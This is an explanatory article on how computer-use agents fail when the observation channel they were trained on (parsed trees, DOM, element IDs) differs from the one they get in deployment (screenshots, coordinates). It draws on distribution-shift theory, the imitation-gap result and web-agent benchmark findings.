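# Observation-channel mismatch between training and deployment in computer-use agents

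## What does a computer-use agent see, and how does it choose where to click?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the same interface people use. Given a request such as "file this expense claim", it opens windows, reads forms, clicks buttons and types, on a website, a phone or a desktop. To do this, it needs a representation of what the software is currently showing. Developers can supply a picture of the screen, a text listing of its controls, or a combination of the two. The form they choose is the agent's *observation channel*. An *observation-channel mismatch* occurs when an agent is trained on one channel but receives another in deployment. The agent may then plan sensibly but be unable to click the right button reliably.

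### The loop

Agents of this kind run in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient GUI Agents*, a survey of systems that work through graphical interfaces, write one turn of the loop as

$$a_t \sim \pi(g, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $g$ is the user's goal, $o_t$ is the current observation, $m_t$ is what the agent has kept from earlier steps, and $a_t$ is the next action. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the learned rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does next. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same formula with a set of constraints added, and they stress that $o_t$ is always a partial view of the software's true state. Windows change independently of the agent's actions, and a permission prompt may appear after the agent has made its plan.

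After the policy decides to press Save, the agent still has to match "the Save button" to a target the computer can act on, either a specific element or a specific point on the screen. This matching step is called *grounding*. In the pipeline that Bai and colleagues describe, it comes between reasoning about the next subgoal and executing the action. Some systems have a separate module for grounding, while others do everything in one model, where grounding can't be observed separately. The target depends on the observation channel, even when the plan to press Save stays the same.

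The model acts through a layer of ordinary software called the *harness*, which captures each observation, formats it, sends it to the model and carries out the action the model returns. OpenAI uses the word this way in a notebook about connecting its models to desktops hosted by the company Daytona. Other documentation uses "executor" or "driver" for much the same part.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation describes a loop between the developer's application and the model. The application sends the model a task, and the model replies with one or more calls, such as a left click at (512, 742) followed by a request for a screenshot. The application runs the calls in order and returns the results along with the new image. The loop repeats until the model answers in plain text. If one call in a batch fails, the application skips the rest, because later calls usually depend on earlier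 ones.

Whoever writes the harness therefore chooses the observation channel, so two deployments can run the same model weights on observations that have almost nothing in common.

### The channels

A **screenshot** is the simplest to produce. The harness gets an image of the display from the operating system or the browser. In Anthropic's reference setup, the display is virtual, a Linux desktop with no monitor attached. The image shows what a person would see at that moment, so it has no hidden labels, no list of what is clickable, and nothing below the edge of the window. But it works for any software that draws on a screen.

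The **DOM**, or Document Object Model, is the browser's tree of a page's elements. The browser builds it from the page's code and updates it as scripts run. It includes even invisible elements, which makes it very long. Bai and colleagues cite a web agent, Agent-E, whose raw DOM input could reach 800,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Developers therefore tend to trim the DOM before giving it to an agent.

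Software also publishes an **accessibility tree**, which lists controls and content by role and label for screen readers and other assistive tools. Cloudflare (2026) documents a service that returns this tree for a web page. Its sample reply for the placeholder site example.com contains only a root named "Example Domain", a heading with the same words and a link named "Learn more". Desktop programs can have accessibility trees too. The tree in *Spider2-V*, a benchmark of data-engineering tasks (Cao, Lei and colleagues, 2024), records the status, position and text of each element. Cloudflare's sample has no positions, so two formats that are both called accessibility trees can give an agent different information. Real trees also have gaps and errors.

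**Set-of-marks** labels elements on the screenshot with numbers. Cao and colleagues take the coordinates of visible elements from the accessibility tree, draw a numbered box around each one on the screenshot, and insert the same numbers into a shortened copy of the tree. The boxes appear in the image, but this method places them using the tree, so a button missing from the tree gets no box even if it is clearly visible in the screenshot.

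A **screen parser** works from the pixels alone. OmniParser, the best-known example in Bai and colleagues' survey, uses two additional models to convert a screenshot into a semi-structured description of regions, their functions and their layout, and it can pass on only the 50 most relevant elements. This gives the policy something like a tree even when the software doesn't supply one. Chen and colleagues point out that when the parsed list is incomplete or distorted, the reasoning based on it can stay confidently wrong.

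The last channel is the **pixel stream of a remote desktop**. The program runs on another machine, and the local machine receives video of it. A local harness can still request an accessibility tree, but that tree describes the viewer window, not the program shown inside it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documentation lists remote-desktop surfaces, embedded video and interfaces drawn on a canvas among the content that often has no useful node in the tree. The remote program may have an excellent tree on its own machine, but the local harness doesn't receive it.

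### A page after the parser has finished with it

*Parser-normalised state* is an interface that a program or model has reduced to a uniform list of elements before the policy receives it. In *WEBSERV*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a training environment for web agents around such a parser.

1. The parser filters. It drops scripts and style sheets, elements that the page's styling hides, elements with no width or height, and anything off-screen that scrolling cannot reach. Only a short list of permitted attributes survives.
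2. It flattens the tree, collapsing chains of wrapper elements that carry no meaning and pruning empty ones. Input boxes and drop-down menus stay, since they may legitimately be empty.
3. It works out what is interactive. A native button counts as clickable, as does a link with an address, an element with a click handler or one whose accessibility role is button or link. So does anything over which the mouse cursor would turn into a pointing hand. Disabled elements don't count.
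4. It gives every interactive element a readable name, based on its visible text or placeholder and on the names of its parent elements, with a number on the end if two would otherwise clash.
5. It records current state: what each text field contains, whether the user can edit it, which option in a menu is selected.
6. It outputs one JSON object (a standard text format for structured data) with the stripped page, the clickable elements, the hoverable ones, the inputs and the menus.

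The agent acts by giving one of those names. There is no scroll action, because the environment automatically scrolls the target into view. The environment then waits for network traffic to stop before returning the next observation. A policy trained here never has to scroll and rarely has to determine whether a grey rectangle is a button or a decoration. In text mode, it also gets no layout information. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that items arranged in a grid arrive as a flat list that doesn't show which column each was in.

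The third step has a large effect on success rates. An ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution, gave every element an identifier and deleted the marking that set the clickable ones apart. The observation was still text from the same pages, and the only change was that the model, rather than the parser, had to judge which elements were clickable. On tasks in a content-management system, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 28.6% to 8.6% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 62.9% to 34.3%. The only increase was for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on tasks in GitLab, a site for managing code, where its success rate went from 50.0% to 53.3%. That is a difference of one task, since the GitLab scores all move in steps of a thirtieth. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the size of the drop may well be different for current ones.

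They also trained policies in this format. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, improved its average score across three groups of tasks from 24.5% to 57.3%. It first learned to imitate recorded runs of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then practiced with a reward for success, which is called reinforcement learning. Anything it learned about finding controls came from lists that already marked the clickable items.

### Naming an element or naming a point

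An *element-ID action*, such as `click [17]`, names an entry in the observation. The harness looks up which node it labelled 17 and acts on that node. A *coordinate action*, such as `click (412, 633)`, specifies a point on the screen. The harness moves the pointer there and clicks whatever is underneath.

The observation channel usually determines whether an agent can pick a click target by identifier or by coordinates. A bare screenshot contains no identifiers, so the agent has to give a point. If the agent gets a tree without positions, it can name the button but has no basis for guessing where the button is on the screen. Some channels allow both. The tree in *Spider2-V* includes positions, so even a text-only model could read one and produce an action such as `CLICK(560, 200)`. With a set-of-marks image, the agent can name a mark or give a point in the image.

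Clicks by reference and clicks by coordinate fail in different ways. Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, represents the page as a tree with lines such as `button "Submit" [ref=e12]`, and the agent clicks the button by passing back `e12`. These references last only until the page changes. After that, according to Playwright's documentation, the tool returns an error and suggests taking a fresh snapshot. A coordinate doesn't expire, so if the button at (412, 633) moves, the agent clicks whatever has taken its place. One of OpenAI's sample programs guards against this by measuring the permitted control's position again just before clicking and refusing to click if the point falls outside it. It can do this only because it has access to the page's structure.

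Element references and coordinates are not fully interchangeable, even where a tool supports both. In Anthropic's browser tool, setting a form field's value directly or uploading a file requires an element reference, while dragging has to start from a coordinate.

### One page, three ways

Take an invented payroll page with three pending payments, one to a row, each with its own "Approve" button. The user asks the agent to approve Lindgren's payment and no other. As an accessibility tree with identifiers on the buttons, the page might look like this:

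```
heading "Pending payments"
table
  row "Okafor    2,140"
    button "Approve" [16]
  row "Lindgren  3,905"
    button "Approve" [17]
  row "Ruiz      2,660"
    button "Approve" [18]
```

The right action is `click [17]`. To ground it, the agent finds the name in the text and picks the button nested under it, without using the button's position. If the harness lost this nesting by keeping only interactive elements, the agent could be left with three lines reading `button "Approve"` and no way of telling whose payment each one releases.

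In the set-of-marks format, the agent gets a picture of the page with boxes numbered 1, 2 and 3 around the buttons, and the right action is `click [2]`. A shortened tree sometimes comes with the picture, but this example omits it. To choose the right box, the agent has to make a coarse visual judgement that box 2 is level with Lindgren's name. It doesn't need the box's exact position, because the harness already has it.

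With a bare screenshot, say 1280 pixels wide and 800 high, the agent gets the same picture without the boxes. The three buttons are each 32 pixels tall, with centres at (412, 585), (412, 633) and (412, 681). The right action is `click (412, 633)`, so the agent has to find the right row and also produce coordinates inside its button. A click 10 pixels too low still works, but one 20 pixels too low falls in the gap between two buttons and probably does nothing. If the click is 40 pixels too low, a twentieth of the screen's height, the agent approves Ruiz's payment.

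In all three cases, the agent could first write the same plan, "I will approve the payment in Lindgren's row." If the payroll program runs on a remote desktop, the agent gets only the bare screenshot unless somebody adds a screen parser.

### What current products use

Anthropic offers developers two tools with different observation channels. The computer use tool, for whole desktops, works through screenshots and pixel coordinates. The browser use tool adds the accessibility tree, which tags each element with a reference such as `[ref_2]`, so the model can click by reference or by coordinates. Anthropic recommends references wherever the page has a usable tree, and coordinates for anything the tree leaves out. The documentation for both tools uses Claude Opus 5.5 in its examples, so the same model already works with both channels, and in the browser tool it may switch between them during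 a task.

OpenAI's developer guide has a similar split. Its `ComputerToolset` takes screenshots and returns actions with x and y values. Its `BrowserToolset` supplies page text and a list of elements, and the developer's code determines which elements are listed. In the guide's example, a form for printing visitor badges, the page is normalised almost as far as it can be. The programmer typed in the list by hand, with one text box called "name" and one button called "save".

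For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommends a third route, in which the model writes short programs to operate the interface. On a desktop, those programs use screenshot coordinates. In a browser, they have access to Playwright's page object and can address elements through the page's structure, even though the model is instructed to look at a screenshot first. This makes the link between what the model observes and how it acts looser than in any other setup in this group. OpenAI tells website owners that the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its consumer browser, uses ARIA tags, the roles and labels that also support screen readers, to help interpret pages.

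Google's tool comes closer to using only pixels. According to Google's *Computer use* guide, the developer sends a screenshot of a browser, phone or desktop, and the model returns a point with each coordinate between 0 and 999, which the harness converts to pixels. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the recommended model, and Gemini 4 Argon also supports the tool. The sample code sends the page's web address as text with each new screenshot, but no tree. Chromium's *Annotated Page Content (APC)* documentation, from the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, describes a structured, actionable tree of a page for "downstream clients", but doesn't name them, so it doesn't show that Gemini receives the tree.

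These are the channels the models accept when they run. A developer cannot infer from the list of supported tools how much each channel was used in training.

### When the channel changes

Chen and colleagues named the problem in May 2026, in a single paragraph of their survey, and called it an under-discussed risk. They warn that a model trained on parser-normalised or DOM-rich state can do well on benchmarks, then fail when it gets only screenshots or a streamed picture. Training on screenshots can instead lead a model to ignore structure that would have made it more precise. They argue that the policy may seem to carry over to the new channel even though finding the right control has become a different task.

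In the first direction, the agent on the payroll page has always answered `click [17]` and now has to produce coordinates such as (412, 633). It can identify which payment to approve, but it may never have had to give the location of anything on the screen. In the second direction, the agent receives the tree, with Lindgren's button plainly labelled, but still estimates a point from the screenshot. That agent may well succeed most of the time, so the mismatch causes occasional avoidable errors rather than a collapse, which makes it harder to notice.

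The survey's wider framework separates the stage where a failure becomes visible from the stage that introduced it, and it counts connecting an agent to its observation channels as a deployment decision. On that view, the misplaced click appears while the agent is running, but the fault was introduced when someone connected the policy to a channel it hadn't been trained on. The argument seems right, but the survey's paragraph neither reports nor cites any experiments, so a developer can't learn from it how often either failure happens or how large the loss is.

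## What kind of distribution shift is a change of observation channel?

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. One example is moving an agent to an unfamiliar website. Another is switching its input from page structure to screenshots, which changes how a page is represented even when the page itself stays the same. Both can lower the agent's success rate, but researchers developed most of the standard theory for milder shifts than a change of channel.

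### Same software, different view

The usual model of an agent that sees only part of its surroundings is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, a benchmark of tedious web chores, describe browsing agents this way. The model has five parts:

- The state, $s$, is everything about the software that affects what happens next. On the payroll page, it includes the pending payments, who is logged in and how far the page has scrolled. The agent never sees $s$ itself.
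- The observation, $o$, is what the harness sends to the agent. $Z(o \mid s)$ is the probability of getting observation $o$ when the software is in state $s$.
- The policy, $\pi(a \mid o)$, is the one from the agent loop, with the goal and the memory of earlier steps left out for brevity.
- The transition rule, $T(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$.
- The reward, $R$, records whether the agent did the task.

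The observation channel is $Z$. Changing it leaves the software's behaviour and the tasks alone:

$$Z_{\text{train}}(o \mid s) \neq Z_{\text{deploy}}(o \mid s), \qquad T \text{ and } R \text{ unchanged}$$

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a change of observation channel an observation-mechanism shift and lists it separately from a shift in the transition dynamics $T$. A new payroll website would change $T$, because the Approve button might open a confirmation page. A new task, such as rejecting payments, would change the reward $R$. When only the channel changes, pressing Approve in Lindgren's row still releases Lindgren's payment.

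Robotics has long faced a version of this problem, because robots often learn in simulation and then have to work in the real world. *BIFROST* (2026) models this as two POMDPs and uses the term "perceptual gap" for the difference in what the camera shows for the same underlying state. But a simulator also gets the physics slightly wrong, so the robot faces new dynamics as well. A computer-use agent can practise on the same program it will later operate, so its observations can change while the dynamics stay almost the same. The harness can still change the dynamics a little. For example, Lu and colleagues' training environment scrolls to each target and waits for the network, and a policy that moves from there to plain screenshots has to do both itself.

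*Reward as Observation* (2026) considers two environments with the same states, transitions, actions and rewards but different observations. It concludes that a policy trained in one must be retrained from scratch for the other unless some assumption links the observations. Current computer-use models avoid the most basic form of this problem because they accept both text and images, and because their earlier training links, for example, the word "Approve" to pictures of that word. They will produce some action on either channel, so a mismatch doesn't trigger an error message.

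### Format, information and actions

Replacing a tree with a screenshot makes three changes at once, and they call for different repairs.

The format changes even where the content stays the same. *Learning to Undo* (2026) gives examples from simulated robots in which only the format changes, such as sensor readings in polar instead of Cartesian coordinates. A short formula would recover the original numbers, but a policy that was never trained on polar coordinates hasn't learned to apply it. On the payroll page, "Lindgren" is a string of characters in the tree and a pattern of dark pixels in the screenshot.

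A change of channel can also remove or add information. No formula can recover a payment number that the screen doesn't show. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (Xu and Wang, 2026) separated the effect of missing or misread content from that of a changed format, using a phone agent trained on text. Listing the correct elements in an unfamiliar order lowered the agent's success rate by 21.8 percentage points, while misread or missing elements in the familiar order lowered it by 47.0.

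The last change is to the actions. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a framework in which the rewards, transitions, starting states and observations may all vary between training and testing, but it assumes that the set of actions stays fixed. A move from element IDs to coordinates breaks that assumption. One way to picture the difference is to ask who works out the point $u$ at which the click lands:

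$$u = \kappa(a, s)$$

With element-ID actions, $\kappa$ is the harness's lookup of the named element, but with coordinate actions it does almost nothing. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of how fast agents work, mouse actions are pixel positions in a 1920 × 1080 screenshot. If a harness shrinks the image, it converts the model's coordinates back to that scale. The model still has to find the button itself, because the conversion only corrects the scale.

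A large amount of work moves from $\kappa$ into the policy. Suppose an agent knows which payment to approve but has learned nothing about where things are on a screen. If it can select the button by ID, it succeeds every time. If it is given a 1280 × 800 screenshot instead, it has to click at random among 1,024,000 points. A button 80 pixels wide and 32 tall covers 2,560 of them, so the agent would hit it about once in 400 attempts. Real models locate buttons better than this, but the example shows that an agent with a perfect plan can have almost any success rate. Developers can keep the old actions by adding a screen parser, but the parser's errors then replace the grounding problem.

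### Why reweighting the training data fails

The best-studied distribution shift is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs $x$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of correct answers $y$ to a given input, stays the same. An example is an agent trained mostly on short forms and deployed mostly on long ones.

The standard remedy is *importance weighting*. The developer multiplies each training example's contribution to the loss by

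$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{deploy}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

If long forms make up a tenth of the training data but half of the deployment data, each long form gets a weight of 5 and each short form a weight of about 0.56. The weighted training loss then estimates the deployment loss.

Importance weighting works only if every input that can occur in deployment could also have occurred in training. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the weighted loss then equals the true loss. When some deployment inputs couldn't have occurred in training, the weighted loss is too low for every classifier, because it leaves out the mistakes on those inputs.

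Fang and colleagues divide distribution shifts into four cases, all with some overlap between training and deployment. A complete switch from trees to screenshots has none. No training example is a screenshot, so $p_{\text{deploy}}(x)$ is zero for each of them and every importance weight is zero. The weighted loss is therefore zero for every policy, including one that always clicks the top left corner. Fang and colleagues extend importance weighting by training directly on labelled examples from the part of deployment that the training data doesn't cover. With no overlap, that part is all of deployment, and the method becomes ordinary training on labelled screenshots.

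Importance weighting may still be difficult between two screenshot setups, although it looks more promising there because both produce images. *Mandoline* (2021) identifies high-dimensional data as a main difficulty for importance weighting, alongside missing coverage. A 1280 × 800 colour screenshot consists of more than three million numbers, and a slight change in scaling or font smoothing alters many of them. The two setups might never produce identical images, even though a person would see no difference.

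Covariate shift assumes that an input has the same correct answer in training and deployment. This fits the fact that the right payment is the same in both channels, but the assumption is nearly empty here because the channels share no inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points spaced evenly along a line. The odd-numbered points are training data with the answer 0, and the even-numbered points are deployment data with the answer 1. Covariate shift holds because no point has two different answers. Yet the rule that fits the training data perfectly gets essentially every deployment point wrong, however finely the two sets are interleaved.

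### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, took an approach that doesn't need the right answers to stay the same. They asked how badly a classifier can do in a new domain, given its error in the old one and the difference between the two. Their theorem covers classifiers $h$ that give yes-or-no answers and come from a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all the possible settings of one network's weights. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

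$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(U_S, U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d \log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the error rate in the target domain, here the deployment channel, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error rate in the source domain, here the training channel. For a payroll agent, the yes-or-no question could be "Is this the button to press?"
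- $\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures how easily one can tell source inputs from target inputs. $U_S$ and $U_T$ are samples of $m'$ unlabelled inputs from each. To estimate the measure, a developer trains a second classifier to guess which domain an input came from. If it gets a fraction $e_S$ of the source inputs and $e_T$ of the target inputs wrong, the value is $2(1 - e_S - e_T)$. Guessing at random gives 0, and perfect separation gives 2. The subscript restricts the second classifier to rules that mark where two members of $\mathcal{H}$ disagree.
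- The square-root term allows for the limited size of the samples. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, a measure of how flexible the class is.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single member of $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. It is large if no one rule works well in both domains.

Suppose an agent with a 5% error rate in training moves to a new website but keeps its channel. If the second classifier mislabels 30% of the pages from each site, the divergence is 0.8, and half of that is 0.4. The bound is then 45% plus the last two terms, which is loose but still rules out some error rates. If the agent instead moves from trees to screenshots, checking whether the input is text or an image separates the two perfectly. For any class flexible enough to express that check, the divergence is 2, and half of that is 1. The bound then exceeds 100%, so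 it no longer limits the error rate.

The sampling term becomes a problem well before that. It is almost 2 with 100,000 inputs from each domain and a VC dimension of only 1,000, which is tiny for a neural network. The formula is therefore unlikely to give a usable number for a real agent, even on its original channel. It is still useful because it separates the question of whether the inputs look different from the question of whether one rule could handle both domains. Only the first can be answered with unlabelled data.

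A bound too loose to be useful doesn't mean the agent will fail. Anthropic offers the same model with a screenshot tool and a tree-based one. A classifier could tell the two kinds of input apart just as easily for that model as for one that had never seen an image, so the bound would be above 100% for both.

A better learning algorithm can't supply the missing guarantee in general. The impossibility theorems of Ben-David and colleagues cover any algorithm that has labelled source examples but only unlabelled target examples. They show that such an algorithm can fail when inputs in the two domains look very different, even if covariate shift holds and some rule works well in both domains. These are worst-case results, and they don't account for knowledge gained in pretraining. Still, they mean that unlabelled screenshots aren't enough to certify an agent trained on trees, so someone has to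 check whether it clicks the right things.

### Neither channel contains the other

It would simplify matters if the tree were always the richer source, or the screenshot were. The statistician David Blackwell gave "richer" an exact meaning in the early 1950s. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it in terms of *garbling*. Channel $Z_2$ is a garbling of channel $Z_1$ if some procedure $g$, which sees only the first observation, can produce the second:

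$$Z_2(o_2 \mid s) = \sum_{o_1} g(o_2 \mid o_1)\, Z_1(o_1 \mid s) \quad \text{for every state } s$$

A half-size screenshot is a garbling of the full-size one, because anyone with the large image can shrink it. By Blackwell's theorem, $Z_2$ is a garbling of $Z_1$ exactly when every decision-maker can do at least as well with $Z_1$ as with $Z_2$ on every task. In that case $Z_1$ *dominates* $Z_2$.

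The theorem is about the best possible use of each channel, which seriously limits its application to trained networks. A parser that works from pixels alone produces a garbling of the screenshot, so its list can't contain more information about the software than the screenshot does. But an agent trained on lists may do much better with the parser than without it. Adding the tree to the screenshot can't hurt an ideal agent, which could ignore the tree, but it may confuse a screenshot agent that has never seen such input.

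The ordering is also only partial. It is a demanding standard, and many pairs of sources have no ranking (*Weighted Garbling*, 2024). If one task strictly favours the first source and another strictly favours the second, neither source is a garbling of the other (*Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms*, 2021). One task that strictly favours screenshots and one that strictly favours trees are therefore enough to show that the two have no ranking.

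*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for the safety of web agents, deliberately includes examples of both. Its Modality Challenge has 80 tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. In 40 of them, the answer is visible on the screen but absent from the accessibility tree. In one task, some contact rows have green or pink backgrounds, and the agent must count the rows of a given colour. The tree lists the same 12 rows without their colours. In another, the agent must read the third quarter's revenue from a bar chart, but the tree doesn't show that there is a chart. A third task turns the whole table on its side, so "the leftmost contact" can be identified only on the screen.

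The other 40 tasks favour the tree. In one, each contact has a priority level stored in a hidden attribute, which the benchmark's tree includes but the screen never displays, so an agent cannot read it from screenshots. A second task is a weaker example because the answer is missing only from the initial screenshot. The task adds a 50-row table, and the agent must give the name in row 45, but the screenshot shows only about the first 33 rows. The tree includes the name immediately, while an agent with screenshots needs only an extra step to scroll down and read it.

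These tasks use an accessibility tree. The full DOM might do better, because a colour set by a style rule leaves a trace in the page's code but not in the accessibility tree. So structured formats don't all have the same place in Blackwell's ordering, and a developer has to compare the particular formats in use.

Levy and colleagues designed their pages to separate the channels, so the pages show that the problem can occur but are poor evidence of how often it does. *WebChoreArena* provides better evidence of frequency. Its 532 tasks run on four simulated websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum and a site for managing code. Miyai and colleagues labelled each task by the observation it needs.

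| What the task needs | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Either channel is enough | 451 | 84.8% |
| Accessibility tree | 69 | 13.0% |
| Screenshot | 12 | 2.3% |

One of the 69 concerns a product review whose rating looks like four stars on the screen, or 80 out of 100. The tree contains the true value, 78. An agent that reads the picture and averages such ratings will get a wrong answer, and nothing on the page will show the error. The opposite happens on the shop's administration pages, where the stars are icons that don't appear in the tree.

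These shares depend on the tasks. The benchmark favours chores that involve collecting and adding up a lot of text, which suits a tree, and the shares would presumably be very different for a benchmark of design software. I think the 85% is still the most useful figure for the mismatch question. If it is close to typical, most tasks remain possible after a change of channel, and an agent that fails them has failed to cope with the new format or actions, which more training could fix. Whether the remaining 15% are possible depends on which channel the agent ends up with, and training cannot recover a value that the channel leaves out.

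### Copying a teacher that sees more

Missing information causes a further problem when an agent learns by imitation. A *privileged teacher* is an agent that produces training examples while seeing information its student will not have. For instance, a teacher that reads the page's structure can demonstrate tasks for a student that will get only screenshots.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what such a student learns. Let $f(s)$ be what the student observes in state $s$. If the student can represent any policy based on $f(s)$ and imitates the teacher as closely as possible under the usual cross-entropy loss, then after observation $o$ its policy is

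$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

The student's probabilities are the average of the teacher's over all the states that look like $o$, weighted by how often each occurs in training. Weihs and colleagues call the difference between student and teacher the *imitation gap*. If the teacher would do the same thing in all of those states, the average matches the teacher's probabilities and there is no gap. On the original payroll page, Lindgren's name is visible in the screenshot, so a student could in principle copy the teacher exactly.

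Now change the page so that all three rows read "Lindgren 3,905", for three identical jobs. The user asks the agent to approve payment P-207. The tree includes each row's payment number, but the screen doesn't show it, and P-207 is equally likely to be in any row. There are three possible states and one screenshot. Whatever policy the student has, it must give the same probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ of clicking each row in all three states, because it can't tell them apart. Its chance of approving the right payment is

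$$\tfrac{1}{3}p_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}p_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}p_3 = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_1 + p_2 + p_3) \le \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The student has a one in three chance of clicking the correct row, whether it always clicks the top row or chooses at random. A larger model or a million more demonstrations would not improve that chance, and in a task with several such choices, the chance of getting them all right is the product of the chances for each. The teacher is right every time, but averaging its three certain answers gives the student a probability of one third for each row.

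The ceiling applies to an agent that has to choose from this screenshot alone. A sensible agent would open one of the rows to look for the payment number, or ask the user. If approving the right payment is worth 1, approving a wrong one is worth −1 and asking is worth 0, then guessing is worth $\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3} = -\tfrac{1}{3}$ on average, so asking is better. But the teacher never asks, because it can already see the number, so its demonstrations contain no examples of asking and the student learns to guess.

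Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game of four doors. The first door hides a reward of 1, but opening it takes a code that the agent has to find by trial and error. The other three doors need no code; one hides a reward of 2 and two hide a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which is which and always opens the door worth 2. The student doesn't know, so it would do best to work out the code and collect the reward of 1. Instead, imitation teaches it to pick one of the three unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of $-\tfrac{2}{3}$. Later training with rewards doesn't easily fix this, because the student would have to find a long code by chance after learning never to try it.

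The gap can also come from how elements are numbered. If the teacher's recorded action is `click [17]` and the student gets a screenshot without numbers, nothing in the student's input indicates that Lindgren's button is 17 today and was 23 yesterday. The student would learn to spread probability over ID numbers, even though the button is visible in the screenshot. Converting the teacher's actions to screen coordinates before training fixes this, but it doesn't help with the three identical rows, where the coordinates depend on a payment number that is never in the student's input.

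## Why can an agent look as if it will transfer when it will not?

Even accurate benchmark scores can create the false impression of transfer that Chen and colleagues warned about. A test that changes the website but keeps the same observation channel checks whether the agent can cope with an unfamiliar site, not whether it could find the same buttons in a screenshot.

### New websites in the same format

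An influential early example is a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, recorded people doing the tasks and saved every page along the way. They trained agents on 1,009 of the tasks and split the rest into three test sets. These are the results for their best agent, built on the language model Flan-T5-XL:

| Test set | What is new to the agent | Tasks | Steps correct | Whole tasks correct |
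|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | The task | 252 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Cross-website | The website | 177 | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| Cross-domain | The whole subject area | 912 | 39.6% | 2.9% |

Every page went through the same preparation. Simple rules removed elements that were invisible or carried little meaning, which cut the average page from 1,135 elements to 580. A small language model then ranked the remaining elements, and a larger model received the top 50 as multiple-choice questions, each with up to five elements and a "none" option. An airline's page and a library's page therefore both reached the agent as short lists of labelled HTML elements.

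The 13-point drop from new tasks to new websites reflects the difficulty of handling unfamiliar wording and routes through a site, and of picking out elements the agent had never seen. But the agent never had to work out where anything was on a screen. The training environment that Lu and colleagues built removes even more of the perceptual work, because its parser also marks which elements are clickable. In both cases, a cross-website score measures planning, and some text-to-text matching, much more than perception.

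Two other features inflated the scores. *AdaptAgent* (2024) reports that the cross-task set overlaps substantially with the training tasks, and it rebuilt the split to reduce the overlap. Deng and colleagues also gave the agent the correct history of earlier actions at each step. An agent that chose the wrong button at step two therefore began step three as if it had chosen the right one, so the step score doesn't capture how a mistake affects later steps.

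### The same plan, matched to different things

"Click the Save button" is an equally good plan on any channel, but it reveals little about the click that follows. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) showed this in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. They gave screenshots of Mind2Web pages to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and had it describe the next action in words. Then they compared ways of turning the description into an action.

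When a person picked out the element that the model meant, 62% to 65% of steps were correct, depending on the test set. The range was 33% to 42% when the model picked from a text list of elements, and 14% to 24% when it used numbered boxes drawn on the screenshot. These ranges are rough because each test set had only 30 tasks. But the descriptions came from the same model looking at the same pages, so most of the difference must come from matching the descriptions to elements. Anyone who read only the descriptions would have rated the three versions about equally.

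Coordinate clicks can go wrong in the same way. In *ProBench* (2025), Claude 4 Sonnet tried to click the search box on Airbnb's homepage but missed it, so it failed every Airbnb task. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't select the number 7 when asked to compute a factorial. Current models probably miss less often, but their written plans are no better evidence of where a click will land.

### When the answer is always on the list

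An agent that works from a screenshot has to decide whether the control it needs is present. A list of candidates can remove that decision. Mind2Web's list didn't remove it entirely, because the top 50 candidates included the right element only 85% to 89% of the time. But the list did remove most of the search, and this affected a well-known result about screenshots.

*CogAgent* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that a model using only screenshots got 58.2% of Mind2Web steps right, compared with 54.4% for a much larger model that read HTML. But its appendix explains that the agent first chose its target from 10 or 50 candidates supplied by Mind2Web's ranker, which had used the page's HTML to narrow down several hundred elements. When Zheng and colleagues had CogAgent locate elements by pixel position, it got between 13% and 18% of steps right. The two results aren't directly comparable,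 because only Hong and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on Mind2Web. The lower figures are still somewhat relevant to a developer who plans to use raw screenshots, which come with no candidates.

A list can also make an agent worse at recognising that nothing needs doing. In *Detecting Pipeline Failures through Fine-Grained Analysis of Web Agents*, Röder, Juneja and colleagues (2025) scored the stages of Zheng and colleagues' agent separately on 90 tasks. Giving GPT-4o a lettered list of elements raised its grounding score, which counts only cases where the right element was among the options, from 62.9% to 69.6%, but its final score fell from 54.3% to 51.0%.

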